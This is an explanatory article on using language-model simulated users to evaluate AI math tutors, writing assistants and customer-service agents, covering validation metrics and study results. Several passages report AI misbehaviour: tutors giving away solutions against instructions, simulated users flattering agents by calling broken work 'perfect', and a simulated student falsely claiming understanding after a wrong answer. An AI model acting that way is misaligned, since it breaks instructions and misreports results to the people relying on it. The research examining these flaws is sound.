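# Simulated users in the evaluation of AI tutors and document assistants

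## What is a simulated user, and why test tutors and writing assistants with one?

A simulated user, also called a user simulator, is a language model that plays the person in a conversation with an AI system, so that developers can test the system without recruiting people. For example, the developer of a math tutor might give a second model a problem and instructions to act like a student who is stuck on it, let the two exchange messages, and then score the result. Researchers use simulated users to test tutors, writing assistants, customer-service agents and coding assistants. The main open question about all these tests is whether the scores would be the same with real people.

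A recorded lesson shows why a tutor needs this kind of test. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to talk to AI tutors and writing assistants. One worker asked GPT-4 Turbo for help finding how many ordered pairs of positive integers have a harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of the reciprocals) of 20. The worker first asked what a harmonic mean is. When the tutor offered to go on after its next explanation, the worker answered "Yes, please." The worker later guessed "5 and 15?", which the tutor checked and found wrong, since 1/5 + 1/15 is 4/15 and the problem needs 1/10. The worker then objected to the pair 20 and 20, believing that two separate variables could not be the same number.

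Replaying that person's messages in order would be a poor way to test a different tutor on the same lesson, because the messages respond to what the first tutor said. "Yes, please" makes sense only if the tutor has just offered something, and the objection about 20 makes sense only if the tutor has proposed that pair. If a tutor had opened by asking the student to try a few numbers, the same person would have sent a different second message, and a good tutor would then have to adapt to it. Testing how a tutor does this requires something that can respond to the tutor. Some benchmarks, such as MT-Bench, use pre-written user messages instead, and Dou and colleagues describe the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow.

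### Three roles and a loop

The set-up has three roles. The simulated user writes the person's messages, the assistant is the system under test, and the rater (a person or another language model) scores the finished conversation. Dou and colleagues give a formula for each side of a turn. In simplified notation, the user's message $m$ is:

$$m = U(K, S, h)$$

Here $U$ is the simulated user, $K$ is what the user knows and wants, $S$ is a description of how the user writes and interacts, and $h$ is the conversation so far. The assistant $A$ then produces its reply $r$:

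$$r = A(J, h, m)$$

$J$ is the assistant's own information. Both messages join the history, and the next turn begins. $K$ and $S$ do not appear in the second formula, so the assistant has to work out what the user knows and wants from the messages alone.

In a math lesson, the simulated student's prompt contains the problem, the conversation so far and instructions to act like someone who is good at arithmetic but struggling with this problem. The model may make the mistakes a real student might make, but should not ask about trivial steps. A fuller version adds a user profile drawn from a real person's conversation. In some versions, the model writes out its thoughts before its message, but the tutor sees only the message. The tutor also has the problem and is instructed not to give the solution away.

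After each reply, the simulated student either writes another message or outputs the words "terminate conversation". Its instructions let it stop when it understands enough to solve the problem, when the tutor has explained everything and there is nothing left to say, or when the conversation is going nowhere. A simulated user working on a document stops when satisfied or when the assistant is no longer helping. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that real people typically leave without telling the assistant why. For documents, Dou and colleagues added a separate prompt that reviews the user's messages and identifies the last turn that still contributed to the text.

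For tutoring, the rater then receives the problem, the transcript and a description of what each band of scores from 1 to 10 means. Other prompts extract the student's final answer and compare it with the answer key. For documents, one prompt scores the conversation and another scores the finished text against the preferences of the user who asked for it.

### What the user has to keep back

This loop only tests something if the user has information that the assistant lacks. In another of the recorded conversations, a person who wanted to thank a colleague began by asking only for help with a thank-you note. In the second message, they explained that the colleague had filled in at work, and asked for a casual tone and fewer than 200 words. They didn't mention the storm damage to their house until the third. If the assistant had known all of this at the start, it could have written the note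 in one go, and the conversation wouldn't have tested how it gathers information or handles revisions.

Users form some of their preferences during the conversation. The same person later asked the assistant to change "coffee's on me" to "dinner's on me". Nobody could have put that preference in a brief, because it was a reaction to something the assistant had written.

In tutoring, unlike writing assistance, the tutor supplies the content, here mathematics, and the student's private information is mostly their state of understanding: which ideas are clear, shaky or missing. It is easy to give a simulated user a fact that the writing assistant doesn't have, such as the occurrence of a storm, but a model playing a student may have to act as if it did not know algebra.

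Designers of a simulated user must decide how much to tell it. Naous and colleagues found that they couldn't steer it toward the task being tested if they gave it no goal, and that it repeated its instructions if the goal spelled out everything. They settled on a short statement of the overall aim and left the details to the model. For document tasks, SimulatorArena gives the simulated user the person's full preparatory notes and tells it to share them gradually. This keeps the facts of the case fixed but depends on the model following that instruction, because the test becomes a single request again if the model shares everything in its first message.

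### Cheap, quick and the same for everyone

The obvious reason to test with simulated users is that they cost far less than people. In a study by Dou and colleagues, a tutoring conversation cost about $0.09 with a profile-based simulated user and $5.33 with a person. For documents, the figures were $0.10 and $6.50. The study then tested 18 assistants on 50 math problems each. At those rates, the 900 tutoring conversations would cost about $81 with simulated users and about $4,800 with people.

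The price per conversation somewhat understates the method's cost, though, because it leaves out the cost of first checking whether the simulated users give the right results. Here that took 909 conversations with real people, at a total of around $10,000, plus roughly $50,000 in model fees across all the experiments. Developers can avoid most of that cost if they reuse the same set-up on the same kind of task, but probably not if they move to a new kind.

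Simulated users also save time. The conversations with people took more than twenty minutes each, and someone had to recruit the workers and filter out careless submissions. Simulated conversations can run in parallel and need no scheduling, so a team can test each new version of an assistant, not just the one it is about to ship.

Simulated users can make comparisons between assistants fairer. In the human study, people chose their own problems and the researchers assigned assistants at random, so no two tutors were tested on the same set of lessons. People also differ a lot. In 12 of the 34 pairs of people who took the same problem to the same tutor, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. When only a few people try each assistant, a good score may partly reflect which people it happened to get. It is also hard to bring the same people back six months later to test the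 next model. With simulated users, researchers can test every assistant, including later models, with the same profiles on the same problems.

In SimulatorArena, the simulated user is "the same" for each tutor only in its starting point. It chooses its words with some randomness, and the conversations diverge anyway once two tutors have given different first replies. Replaying the exact messages would bring back the problem with pre-written questions.

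All these advantages depend on simulated users behaving enough like people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulated users were too cooperative.

### Where the method came from

Artificial users are older than large language models. Dialogue researchers were building statistical models of user behavior by 1997, according to the history in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025). A decade later, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced a widely copied design in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Their simulated user has a goal and an agenda, which is a stack of things it still has to tell the system. If the goal is to find a bar that serves beer, the simulated user takes the top two items off the stack and tells the system "type: bar,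 drinks: beer". The system's reply can push new items onto the stack. People often call this a rule-based user, although *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the framework is probabilistic. Schatzmann and colleagues used it to train a dialogue system and then tested that system with human subjects, a check that many later studies skipped.

Education researchers developed simulated students separately. In the early 1980s they modeled a student's errors as bugs in a procedure, such as always taking the smaller digit from the larger when subtracting. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) traces the line from these models to later programs such as SimStudent, which learned their rules from interaction. In *Two pseudo-students*, VanLehn (1991) argued for testing teaching material on simulated students, because designers should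 find its faults before real students use it and rarely do. By 1994 simulated students had two further uses, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). Teachers could practice on them, and real students could learn by teaching them.

These programs took a lot of manual work because somebody had to anticipate and catalogue the possible errors. Researchers also didn't always check them against real learners. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of the work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half the studies of simulated learners offered no formal validation. Language models removed most of the manual work. According to Naous and colleagues, the usual method now is to prompt a model trained as an assistant to play the user. But when a rule-based student got a subtraction wrong, a researcher could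 point to the faulty rule, which isn't possible with a prompted model.

### τ-bench

The largest comparisons between simulated and real users come from customer service. They use τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated customer gets a written instruction describing what the customer wants. The assistant (called an "agent" in this literature because it takes actions as well as talking) gets a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations.

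In one example, a customer wants to change a flight. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket, which can't be changed under the airline's rules. But the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent is allowed to cancel it and offers to do so. The customer agrees, and the agent records the cancellation in the database.

No rater reads the transcript. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also builds its evaluations on τ-bench, gives two conditions for success. The database must end up in exactly the state that the answer key specifies, and the agent's messages must contain any information the task required. A program checks the messages by searching for the expected strings.

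Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across all 165 tasks and kept the agent and the success check the same. Any systematic difference in results therefore comes from who played the customer.

The check is crude. If the answer key includes a cancellation and a customer reasonably decides to keep the ticket, the task counts as a failure. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, an entry on Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents, also reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Zhou and colleagues reply that people and simulated users faced the same tasks. That addresses most of the concern about wrong keys, but less of the concern about ambiguous instructions, which a person and a model might well interpret differently. Sierra has since released τ²-bench (June 2025) and τ³-bench (March 2026).

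### Felt good, got it right, learned something

A customer-service task can get by with one definition of success. A math lesson has at least three, and they can come apart.

A tutoring conversation can be judged by how it felt, which SimulatorArena measures with a 1–10 rating, and by whether the student ended up with the right answer. In the lessons with real people, users gave the tutor Phi-3 medium an average rating of 5.67, close to the bottom among nine models, yet 79% of them finished with the correct answer, the highest share for any tutor. GPT-4o had almost the same share, 78%, and a rating of 8.41. Phi-3 medium's figures come from only 33 conversations about problems that people picked for themselves, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking. A tutor can also get such a result by giving away the solution. The Phi-3 models were the most prone to ignoring their instructions and doing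 this in the first reply. Dou and colleagues dropped those conversations from the analysis, but a tutor that gave the solution a few messages later would still produce correct answers and little understanding.

Finding out whether the student learned anything takes a separate test, in which the student attempts a new problem of the same kind some time later, without the tutor. Dou and colleagues report ratings and correct answers but no later test. Their instructions to the rater do touch on learning, since the top band requires a student who shows a strong grasp of the material, and the rater is supposed to use the student's feedback as a gauge.

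A simulated student's claim to have learned something is weak evidence that it has. On the harmonic mean problem, a simulated student without a profile followed the tutor to a wrong equation and gave the pairs (6, 30), (30, 6) and (10, 10), which all have a harmonic mean of 10 instead of 20. In its next message, it thanked the tutor and said it felt much more confident about harmonic means. One could check a real student's learning by setting another problem the next day. A simulated student's success on that problem would be harder to interpret, because the model might have been able to solve it before the lesson.

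## How can one tell whether a simulated user stands in for a real one?

One can check four things about a simulated user: whether its messages look like a person's, whether a whole set of simulated users behaves like a whole set of people, whether each one behaves like the particular person it copies, and whether assistants get the same scores with it as with people. A test of tutors or writing assistants needs the scores to match, but researchers have often checked resemblance, which is easier to measure, and assumed the scores would match too.

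A simulated user can match real users in how its interactions are rated but not in how its finished documents are rated. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, had simulated users repeat document tasks that real people had done for SimulatorArena, and a language model rated both sets of conversations from 1 to 10. With one method, RealUserSim, the interaction ratings differed from those of the matching real conversations by 1.39 points on average, which is within the range for two people doing the same task (0.87 to 1.50). But the ratings of the finished documents differed by 5.80 points, compared with 0.85 to 1.48 between two people.

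### Do the messages look human?

The usual check is a version of the Turing test. Dou and colleagues showed a judge, GPT-4o, one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which user was real. They asked twice with the order swapped, because model judges tend to favor one position. If $p$ is the percentage of correct answers, the score is:

$$|p - 50|$$

A judge that can't tell a simulated user from a real one is right half the time, which gives a score of 0. In math tutoring, a simulated student without a profile scored 12.8. Accuracy far below 50% also counts against the simulated user, because a judge that consistently mistakes it for the real person has still detected a difference between them.

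A simulated user's score for passing as a real one depends heavily on the judge. If the judge guessed at random, every simulated user would get a perfect score. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) ran messages from their own simulated user, UserLM-2.0, through three detectors that rate how human a text looks from 0 to 100. UserLM-2.0 averaged 59.2 on Pangram, a general detector of AI text, 36.1 on a detector trained on many simulated users, and 9.4 on a detector trained to recognize UserLM-2.0 itself. They trained a detector of this last kind for each simulated user they tested, and real users averaged 96.4 across those detectors.

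Even with the same judge, the simulated user that looks most human may not produce the most useful ratings. In tutoring experiments by Dou and colleagues, simulated students with a writing-style profile and a limit on message length came closest to fooling the judge. They scored 5.1 (lower is closer), while students with an interaction-style profile and no length limit scored 14.5. But tutor ratings from the interaction-style conversations agreed better with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for the writing-style conversations (1 would mean the same order).

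### Does the population match?

To compare a set of simulated users with a set of people, researchers count how often something happens in each. Zhou and colleagues did this for the τ-bench conversations, using word lists and pattern matching, and turned each pair of rates into a Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

$M$ is the rate among simulated users and $H$ is the rate among people. A perfect match gives 100. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, against 15.3% of people's messages:

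$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 15.3}{49.0 + 15.3} = 47.6$$

The score doesn't show the direction of the error. Simulated customers who were polite in only 4.8% of their messages would get almost the same score, 47.8. The score also doesn't show how a behavior is spread across people. A group can be polite in 15.3% of its messages because everyone is polite in one message out of six or seven, or because a few people are always polite and the rest never are, and these two groups would test an assistant differently.

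Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compare whole distributions instead. Their framework, realsim, starts from about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains, including education, email writing and job applications. In each one, the user spent at least four messages on a single task. A model summarizes the task, and a simulated user then attempts it with a chatbot. Liu and colleagues compare the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions:

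- what the user is asking for in each message, and what feedback the user gives
- the emotions, personal details and knowledge of the subject that the user reveals
- the length of the messages, their readability and vocabulary, and their language errors

For categories such as feedback, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages. Suppose 80% of real messages contain no feedback, 10% praise and 10% criticism, while the simulated figures are 50%, 45% and 5%. The differences are 30, 35 and 5, so the distance is 35, meaning that 35% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real distribution.

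The Wasserstein distance can be used to compare real and simulated users on quantities such as word counts. It is the average amount by which the values in one set would have to move to match the other. If two real users write 50 and 250 words and two simulated users write 150 each, both groups average 150 words, but the distance between them is 100 words.

Liu and colleagues tested seven simulated users this way. Real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues had trained on real users' messages, wrote 90. The distribution of its feedback was also closer to that of real users, with a distance of 6.7 compared with 25.4 to 45.4 for the others. Those six gave far more praise than people do. But UserLM had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came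 from the same public collection as its training data.

Adding a persona made simulated users more like real ones in some respects and less in others. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a persona suited to each task, its distance from real users fell from 5.2 to 2.1 for emotion, barely changed for feedback, and rose from 58.0 to 91.5 for personal details. The simulated users in the study often talked about invented relationships, past events and plans.

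Simulated users can also match real ones well overall but poorly in one domain. For job applications, real people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a résumé, while simulated users played by GPT-4o mini asked how to improve one. A developer who tested a writing assistant with these simulated users would mostly be testing its advice rather than its writing and editing.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with than people and may therefore make chatbots look better than they are. The second claim is plausible, but realsim doesn't test it, because it never compares the scores chatbots get when talking to simulated users with those they get when talking to real ones.

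### Does each simulated user match its own person?

A simulated population can match the real one even if every individual in it is wrong. Suppose a developer simulates 100 students, each repeating a real student's lesson, and then mixes up their profiles. The overall rates of politeness or question-asking would hardly change, but no simulated student would behave like the real student whose lesson it was repeating.

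Kantharuban and Mueller shuffled the profiles to test whether their measures of individual similarity worked. The similarity score given by a language model fell from 0.38 to 0.21, so it was sensitive to whether the profile belonged to the right person. A second measure, which compares texts the way authorship software does, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The method that copied people best often differed between the two measures.

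A faithful copy can't just replay the person's messages, so *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026; led by a different Zhou from the τ-bench study) checks whether it keeps the person's goal, requirements and manner. For example, one person wanted an image of a payment card and kept asking for 8K resolution. The simulated version had this requirement in its profile and noticed that the image was much smaller, but accepted it as good enough for WhatsApp.

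Keeping a goal is harder to define. Another person wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its topic. The simulated version of this person chose internet mysteries. It got full marks for sticking to the goal on two older checks, but the check by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues recorded a major departure. The older scores are defensible, because the person chose alternate history only after the original assistant suggested it, and might have chosen something else if given other suggestions.

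### Do assistants come out in the same order?

If the purpose of a test is to choose between assistants, what matters is whether simulated users and people put them in the same order. Here are invented ratings for four tutors:

| Tutor | Rating with people | Rank | Rating with simulated users | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| B | 7.9 | 2 | 8.8 | 3 |
| C | 6.7 | 3 | 8.9 | 2 |
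| D | 5.6 | 4 | 8.2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between each tutor's two ranks. With $n$ tutors and no ties, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The simulated ratings are 1.6 points too high on average. This doesn't change which tutor ranks best, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for deciding whether any of the tutors is good enough to release.

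The result also depends on whether one ranks conversations, groups of conversations or tutors. With the interaction-style profile, Dou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for 427 single tutoring conversations, 0.77 for 27 groups (nine tutors at three levels of difficulty) and 0.88 for the nine tutors. The correlation rises because averaging removes much of the variation between individual lessons. A developer can use the figure for tutors when choosing the best tutor, but needs the much weaker figure for conversations when identifying which students a tutor fails.

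Which simulated user looks best can depend on whether researchers rank groups or tutors. The version without a profile had a lower correlation than the interaction-style version for groups (0.61) but a higher one for tutors (0.97). With only nine tutors, a few changes in rank are enough to cause this reversal, so it's weak evidence against profiles. Still, a correlation is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they ranked.

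### Do assistants succeed as often?

When the score is a success rate, researchers can compare the rates directly. *Lost in Simulation* sorts τ-bench tasks into six difficulty levels, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with simulated users. The calibration error is then:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_i w_i \, |H_i - M_i|$$

$H_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $M_i$ is the rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations.

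The two levels with the largest gaps show how this works. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it managed 39.0% with people. Giving the two levels equal weight:

$$\frac{|30.8 - 0| + |39.0 - 60|}{2} = \frac{30.8 + 21.0}{2} = 25.9$$

Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The error formula uses absolute differences because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. For example, the average success rates over two of the levels are 30% with simulated users and 34.9% with people, which looks like a fairly good match.

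Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the study grouped the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. The measured success rate would then tend to rise on a new attempt, whoever played the customer.

Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by judging a task's difficulty from the agent's average success across all the simulated users in their study. They also compared groups of people with each other and found a calibration error of 8.1 points, so zero isn't a realistic target for a simulated user. GPT-4o's error as a simulated customer was nearly as low, at 9.6 points, even though it was more than three times as polite as people.

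A simulated user can also become more human-like but give a less accurate estimate of the agent's success rate with people. Kantharuban and Mueller compared several methods with 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study. When GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer without a persona, a judge could nearly always spot it (a Turing score of 0.44, where lower is better), yet the agent's success rate was within 9 percentage points of its 61% with people. With PPol, a method that searches for ways of writing personas that produce human-like behavior, the Turing score improved to 0.09, but the gap in success rates grew to 22 points.

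The Turing score and the gap in success rates can improve together. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, Kantharuban and Mueller's method improved the Turing score from 0.38 to 0.14 and reduced the gap from 21 points to 12. All these results come from a single agent, so they don't show whether a closer match in success rates also leads to a better ranking of agents.

Success rates can also match for the wrong reasons. If a simulated customer is too helpful in some conversations and forgets its task in others, the errors may cancel out. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore also sorted failures by whether the agent, the user or the test environment caused them. With PPol personas on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the share of failures caused by the user differed by 67 percentage points from the share with real people.

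### Six measures in one number

Zhou and colleagues combine several of these measures in their User-Sim Index:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{CE}) + E}{6}$$

The four $D$ terms are average Dice scores for communication style, the way users give information, clarification, and reactions to errors. CE is the calibration error as a fraction, and $E$ measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's. The column for people in this table compares one group of people with another:

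| Component | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 31.5 | 47.3 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − CE) | 91.9 | 90.4 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 71.2 | 73.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the higher index, but GPT-4o is the better choice for a developer who wants accurate success rates. GPT-4o's calibration error is 7.6 points lower, which adds only 1.3 points to its index because the formula divides by six. GPT-5.1 gains more than that from its style and its reactions to errors. The best of the 31 simulated users, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached an index of 76.0. Zhou and colleagues warn that the index should not replace its components, and they publish both.

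### Testing the checks

To find out whether such checks would catch a bad simulated user, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues broke some on purpose. They took real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like apps, games and designs, and had simulated users repeat each session normally and with a fault. There were ten faults:

- favoring one agent, or staying dissatisfied because of something the original agent had done
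- approving broken work, stopping too early, or stating every requirement at the start
- pursuing a different goal, or forgetting the requirements
- changing the writing style, changing the language, or debugging the agent's work for it

A fault counted as detected if at least one measure in a set of checks reliably gave the faulty version a lower score. The checks from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults. Those from SWE-Together also detected six, and those from VISTA detected five. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index detected none.

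None of the four sets detected favoritism toward one agent, which is a serious gap because favoritism directly distorts a ranking. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, VISTA's measures nearly always gave that group a higher score than a normal one. Simulated users can also approve broken work in normal runs. In two such runs, a simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

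Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a set of checks at three levels. To check the ranking of agents, a model labels the user's reactions, and each conversation gets a satisfaction score:

$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

They then compare the resulting ranking of the agents with the ranking from real sessions. The population check covers the kinds of messages users send, message length and similar statistics, and how much of the information the user supplies. It also covers whether an agent's error changes simulated users' reactions as much as real people's, which Zhou, Hsu and colleagues call outcome sensitivity. The individual check covers goals, requirements and manner.

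These checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the checks, so faults chosen by someone else would be a fairer test. Stopping early raised some of the population scores because the normal simulated users had talked for longer than people do, so cutting them short brought them closer to the real average. The checks are poor at picking out individual bad conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with individual-level faults, the best measure kept only 10% of the normal ones.

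The researchers then scored six simulated users on 351 real sessions, from 0 to 100 at each level:

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

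No simulated user is best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's method ranked 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, compared with 26 for Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 resembled people more closely at the other two levels.

Across the six simulated users, the rank correlation between the population score and the ranking score is about −0.06, so matching the population did not predict usefulness here. The correlation for the individual score is about 0.5. Six simulated users are too few to establish either figure. The reference ranking is also limited because it comes from real users' reactions, labeled by the same model, so it reflects how satisfied people seemed, not whether the work was good.

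### On task and natural in the same conversation

Averages can look acceptable even when no single conversation is usable. Imagine 100 simulated conversations, of which 50 sound natural but leave out most of the task, while the other 50 cover the task but sound like a machine. Half are natural and half are on task, yet none is both. Gul and colleagues therefore propose counting valid conversations, which must meet all of these conditions:

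- The simulated user doesn't copy its instructions, repeat its own messages word for word or start acting as the assistant.
- It ends the conversation itself.
- It conveys at least 80% of the separate pieces of information in the task.
- At least one of the three detectors finds its messages more likely human than not.

GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI built as an assistant, conveyed 79.7% of the information on average when it played the user, but only 6.7% of its conversations were valid, mostly because the others didn't sound natural. The share of valid conversations was 14.1% for the best earlier simulated user and 46.2% for UserLM-2.0, compared with 80.2% for real conversations.

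The measure is imprecise, since one in five real conversations fails it. One cause is the 80% threshold, which lets a user with five pieces of information leave one out but requires a user with four to convey them all. Real conversations pass 82% of the time with five pieces but only 68% with four. The condition for sounding natural is also lenient, since UserLM-2.0 can meet it when Pangram classifies its text as human, even though the detector trained to recognize UserLM-2.0 rarely does.

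Gul and colleagues didn't test whether assistants get the same scores in valid conversations as they would with people. Their own detectors use only the user's messages, and the other conditions for validity don't depend on whether the assistant did good work. A simulated user could therefore explain its task in natural language, approve a broken result, and still count as valid.

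## Can simulated users rate math tutors and writing assistants as people do?

Tests with simulated users can rank math tutors much as people do, but the evidence for writing assistants is weaker. The tests don't predict well how a single conversation will go in either task. Most of the evidence comes from SimulatorArena, which Dou and colleagues published in November 2025. They describe simulated users with profiles of real people as "a practical, scalable alternative to human evaluation". In their main result, profiles raised the rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

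Because a separate language model does the rating, a disagreement with people can come from either the simulated user or the rater.

### 909 conversations with paid workers

Dou and colleagues recruited 107 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 66 took math lessons and 75 wrote documents, so 34 did both. They talked to nine assistants: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2, two Llama 3.1 models and two Phi-3 models. Each assistant gave 50 lessons and helped with 51 documents.

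The workers chose their own tasks, because people who are handed a random problem tend to have shallow conversations about it. For math, they were asked to pick problems they couldn't solve but wanted to learn, from a set of about 1,000 of medium to high difficulty. For documents, they wrote an email or letter, a blog post, or a creative piece. They first had to answer at least six of ten questions from GPT-4o about the document they had in mind. The assistant couldn't see their answers. They were also asked to have at least five meaningful exchanges and not to paste in all these notes at once.

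Afterwards, each person rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Students also submitted an answer to the problem, and writers also rated the finished document. GPT-4o and the lead researcher checked for careless submissions, and the team barred about 6% of the workers.

People's ratings distinguished between the tutors much more clearly than between the writing assistants. The tutors' averages ranged from 5.61 to 8.41. Seven of the nine writing assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the two Phi-3 models did clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. Because most of the writing assistants were rated so similarly, a test can hardly reproduce people's ranking of them.

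### From a conversation to a profile

GPT-4o writes a profile of a real person from their conversation. In tutoring, part of the profile covers what the student knows. The model lists the concepts needed to solve the problem and labels each by whether the student knows it well, partly understands it, struggles with it, or never discussed it. GPT-4o is prompted to describe the student's understanding at the start of the lesson, so that the profile doesn't include what the tutor taught.

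For documents, this part covers what the person wanted from the text, such as its tone or the sign-off of an email. The model first used five conversations to list possible preferences for each type of document, then noted which ones each person had stated.

The rest of the profile covers writing style and interaction style. Dou and colleagues started with 21 attributes of their own, such as spelling and how often the user asks for explanations. They then used a method called contrastive prompting to find attributes they had missed:

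1. They took ten real conversations and had a simulated user without a profile do the same tasks.
2. They showed GPT-4o real and simulated messages together and asked what distinguished the person, leaving out anything already on the list.
3. After ten rounds, they had more than 60 attributes, which another prompt cut down by merging those that overlapped.

The final lists have 29 attributes for tutoring and 28 for documents. They include whether a student uses formal math notation or thinks aloud, and whether a writer revises in small steps. For each attribute, the profile describes the person's habits in two or three sentences without quoting the person.

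Contrastive prompting finds the differences between people and one model, GPT-4o. A newer model might sound unlike people in other ways, and the list of differences would then need updating.

Some versions also set a range for message length. If a person's messages ran from 3 to 43 words, the simulated user had to write between 1 and 45 words. The study compared 11 versions of the simulated user, all based on GPT-4o.

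### Shorter messages, but a different lesson

The most obvious effect of giving simulated users a profile is that their messages get shorter. In tutoring, people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, while simulated students wrote 89.5 without a profile and 23.5 with an interaction-style profile. In document writing, people averaged 32.6 words, while simulated users averaged 123.9 without a profile and 58.2 with a full profile.

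A simulated student can write like the person it imitates and still have a quite different lesson. For the harmonic mean problem, the profile described someone concise and inquisitive, with undergraduate-level math. The simulated student opened with "How do I find the harmonic mean here?" and sent nine short messages, as many as the real person. But unlike the real person, it never guessed a pair or wondered how two variables could both be 20. After the tutor listed the solutions, the simulated student asked when the order of a pair matters in other problems, and the tutor digressed into committees and graph theory.

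This profile covered only interaction style, so the model had no information about what had confused the person. Even so, this kind of profile gave the best agreement with people's ratings in tutoring.

The tutors also wrote longer replies to simulated students with interaction-style profiles, averaging 316 words compared with 170 for people. So even when simulated students and people agree in their ratings, they are rating rather different lessons.

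### Which profile works best?

To compare ratings, Dou and colleagues first adjusted for the fact that some people are more generous than others. They took each person's rating $r$, subtracted that person's average $\bar{r}$, and divided by the standard deviation $s$ of that person's ratings:

$$z = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

They pooled the workers who had done only one or two conversations. They then averaged the ratings within 27 groups, with document conversations grouped by assistant and type of document. These are the rank correlations between people's ratings and those from the simulated conversations:

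| What the simulated user had | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| No profile, and no thoughts written before each message | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Length range only | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Knowledge or document preferences | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Writing style | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Interaction style | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Full profile | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Dou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how open-ended they are. A math problem has one answer, so the course of a lesson depends mostly on how the student asks, replies and reacts. A document can go in many directions, so what the person wants from it also matters. They suggest that writing style has little effect by itself because modern assistants cope well with bad grammar and typos.

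This is plausible, but for documents, much of the full profile's benefit may come simply from making the messages shorter. A length range with no profile did as well as the full profile. The paper's discussion plays down the effect of length limits on documents, yet adding one to a simulated user without a profile raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.55 to 0.71. The full profile does better when the rater scores the finished document instead of the conversation, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.74 for the length range alone.

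The interaction-style profile's lead in tutoring is also uncertain. When both versions had a length range, the correlation was 0.75 for the interaction-style profile and 0.74 for the full profile. The full profile with a length range came first on Pearson's correlation, which uses the size of the ratings and not just their order.

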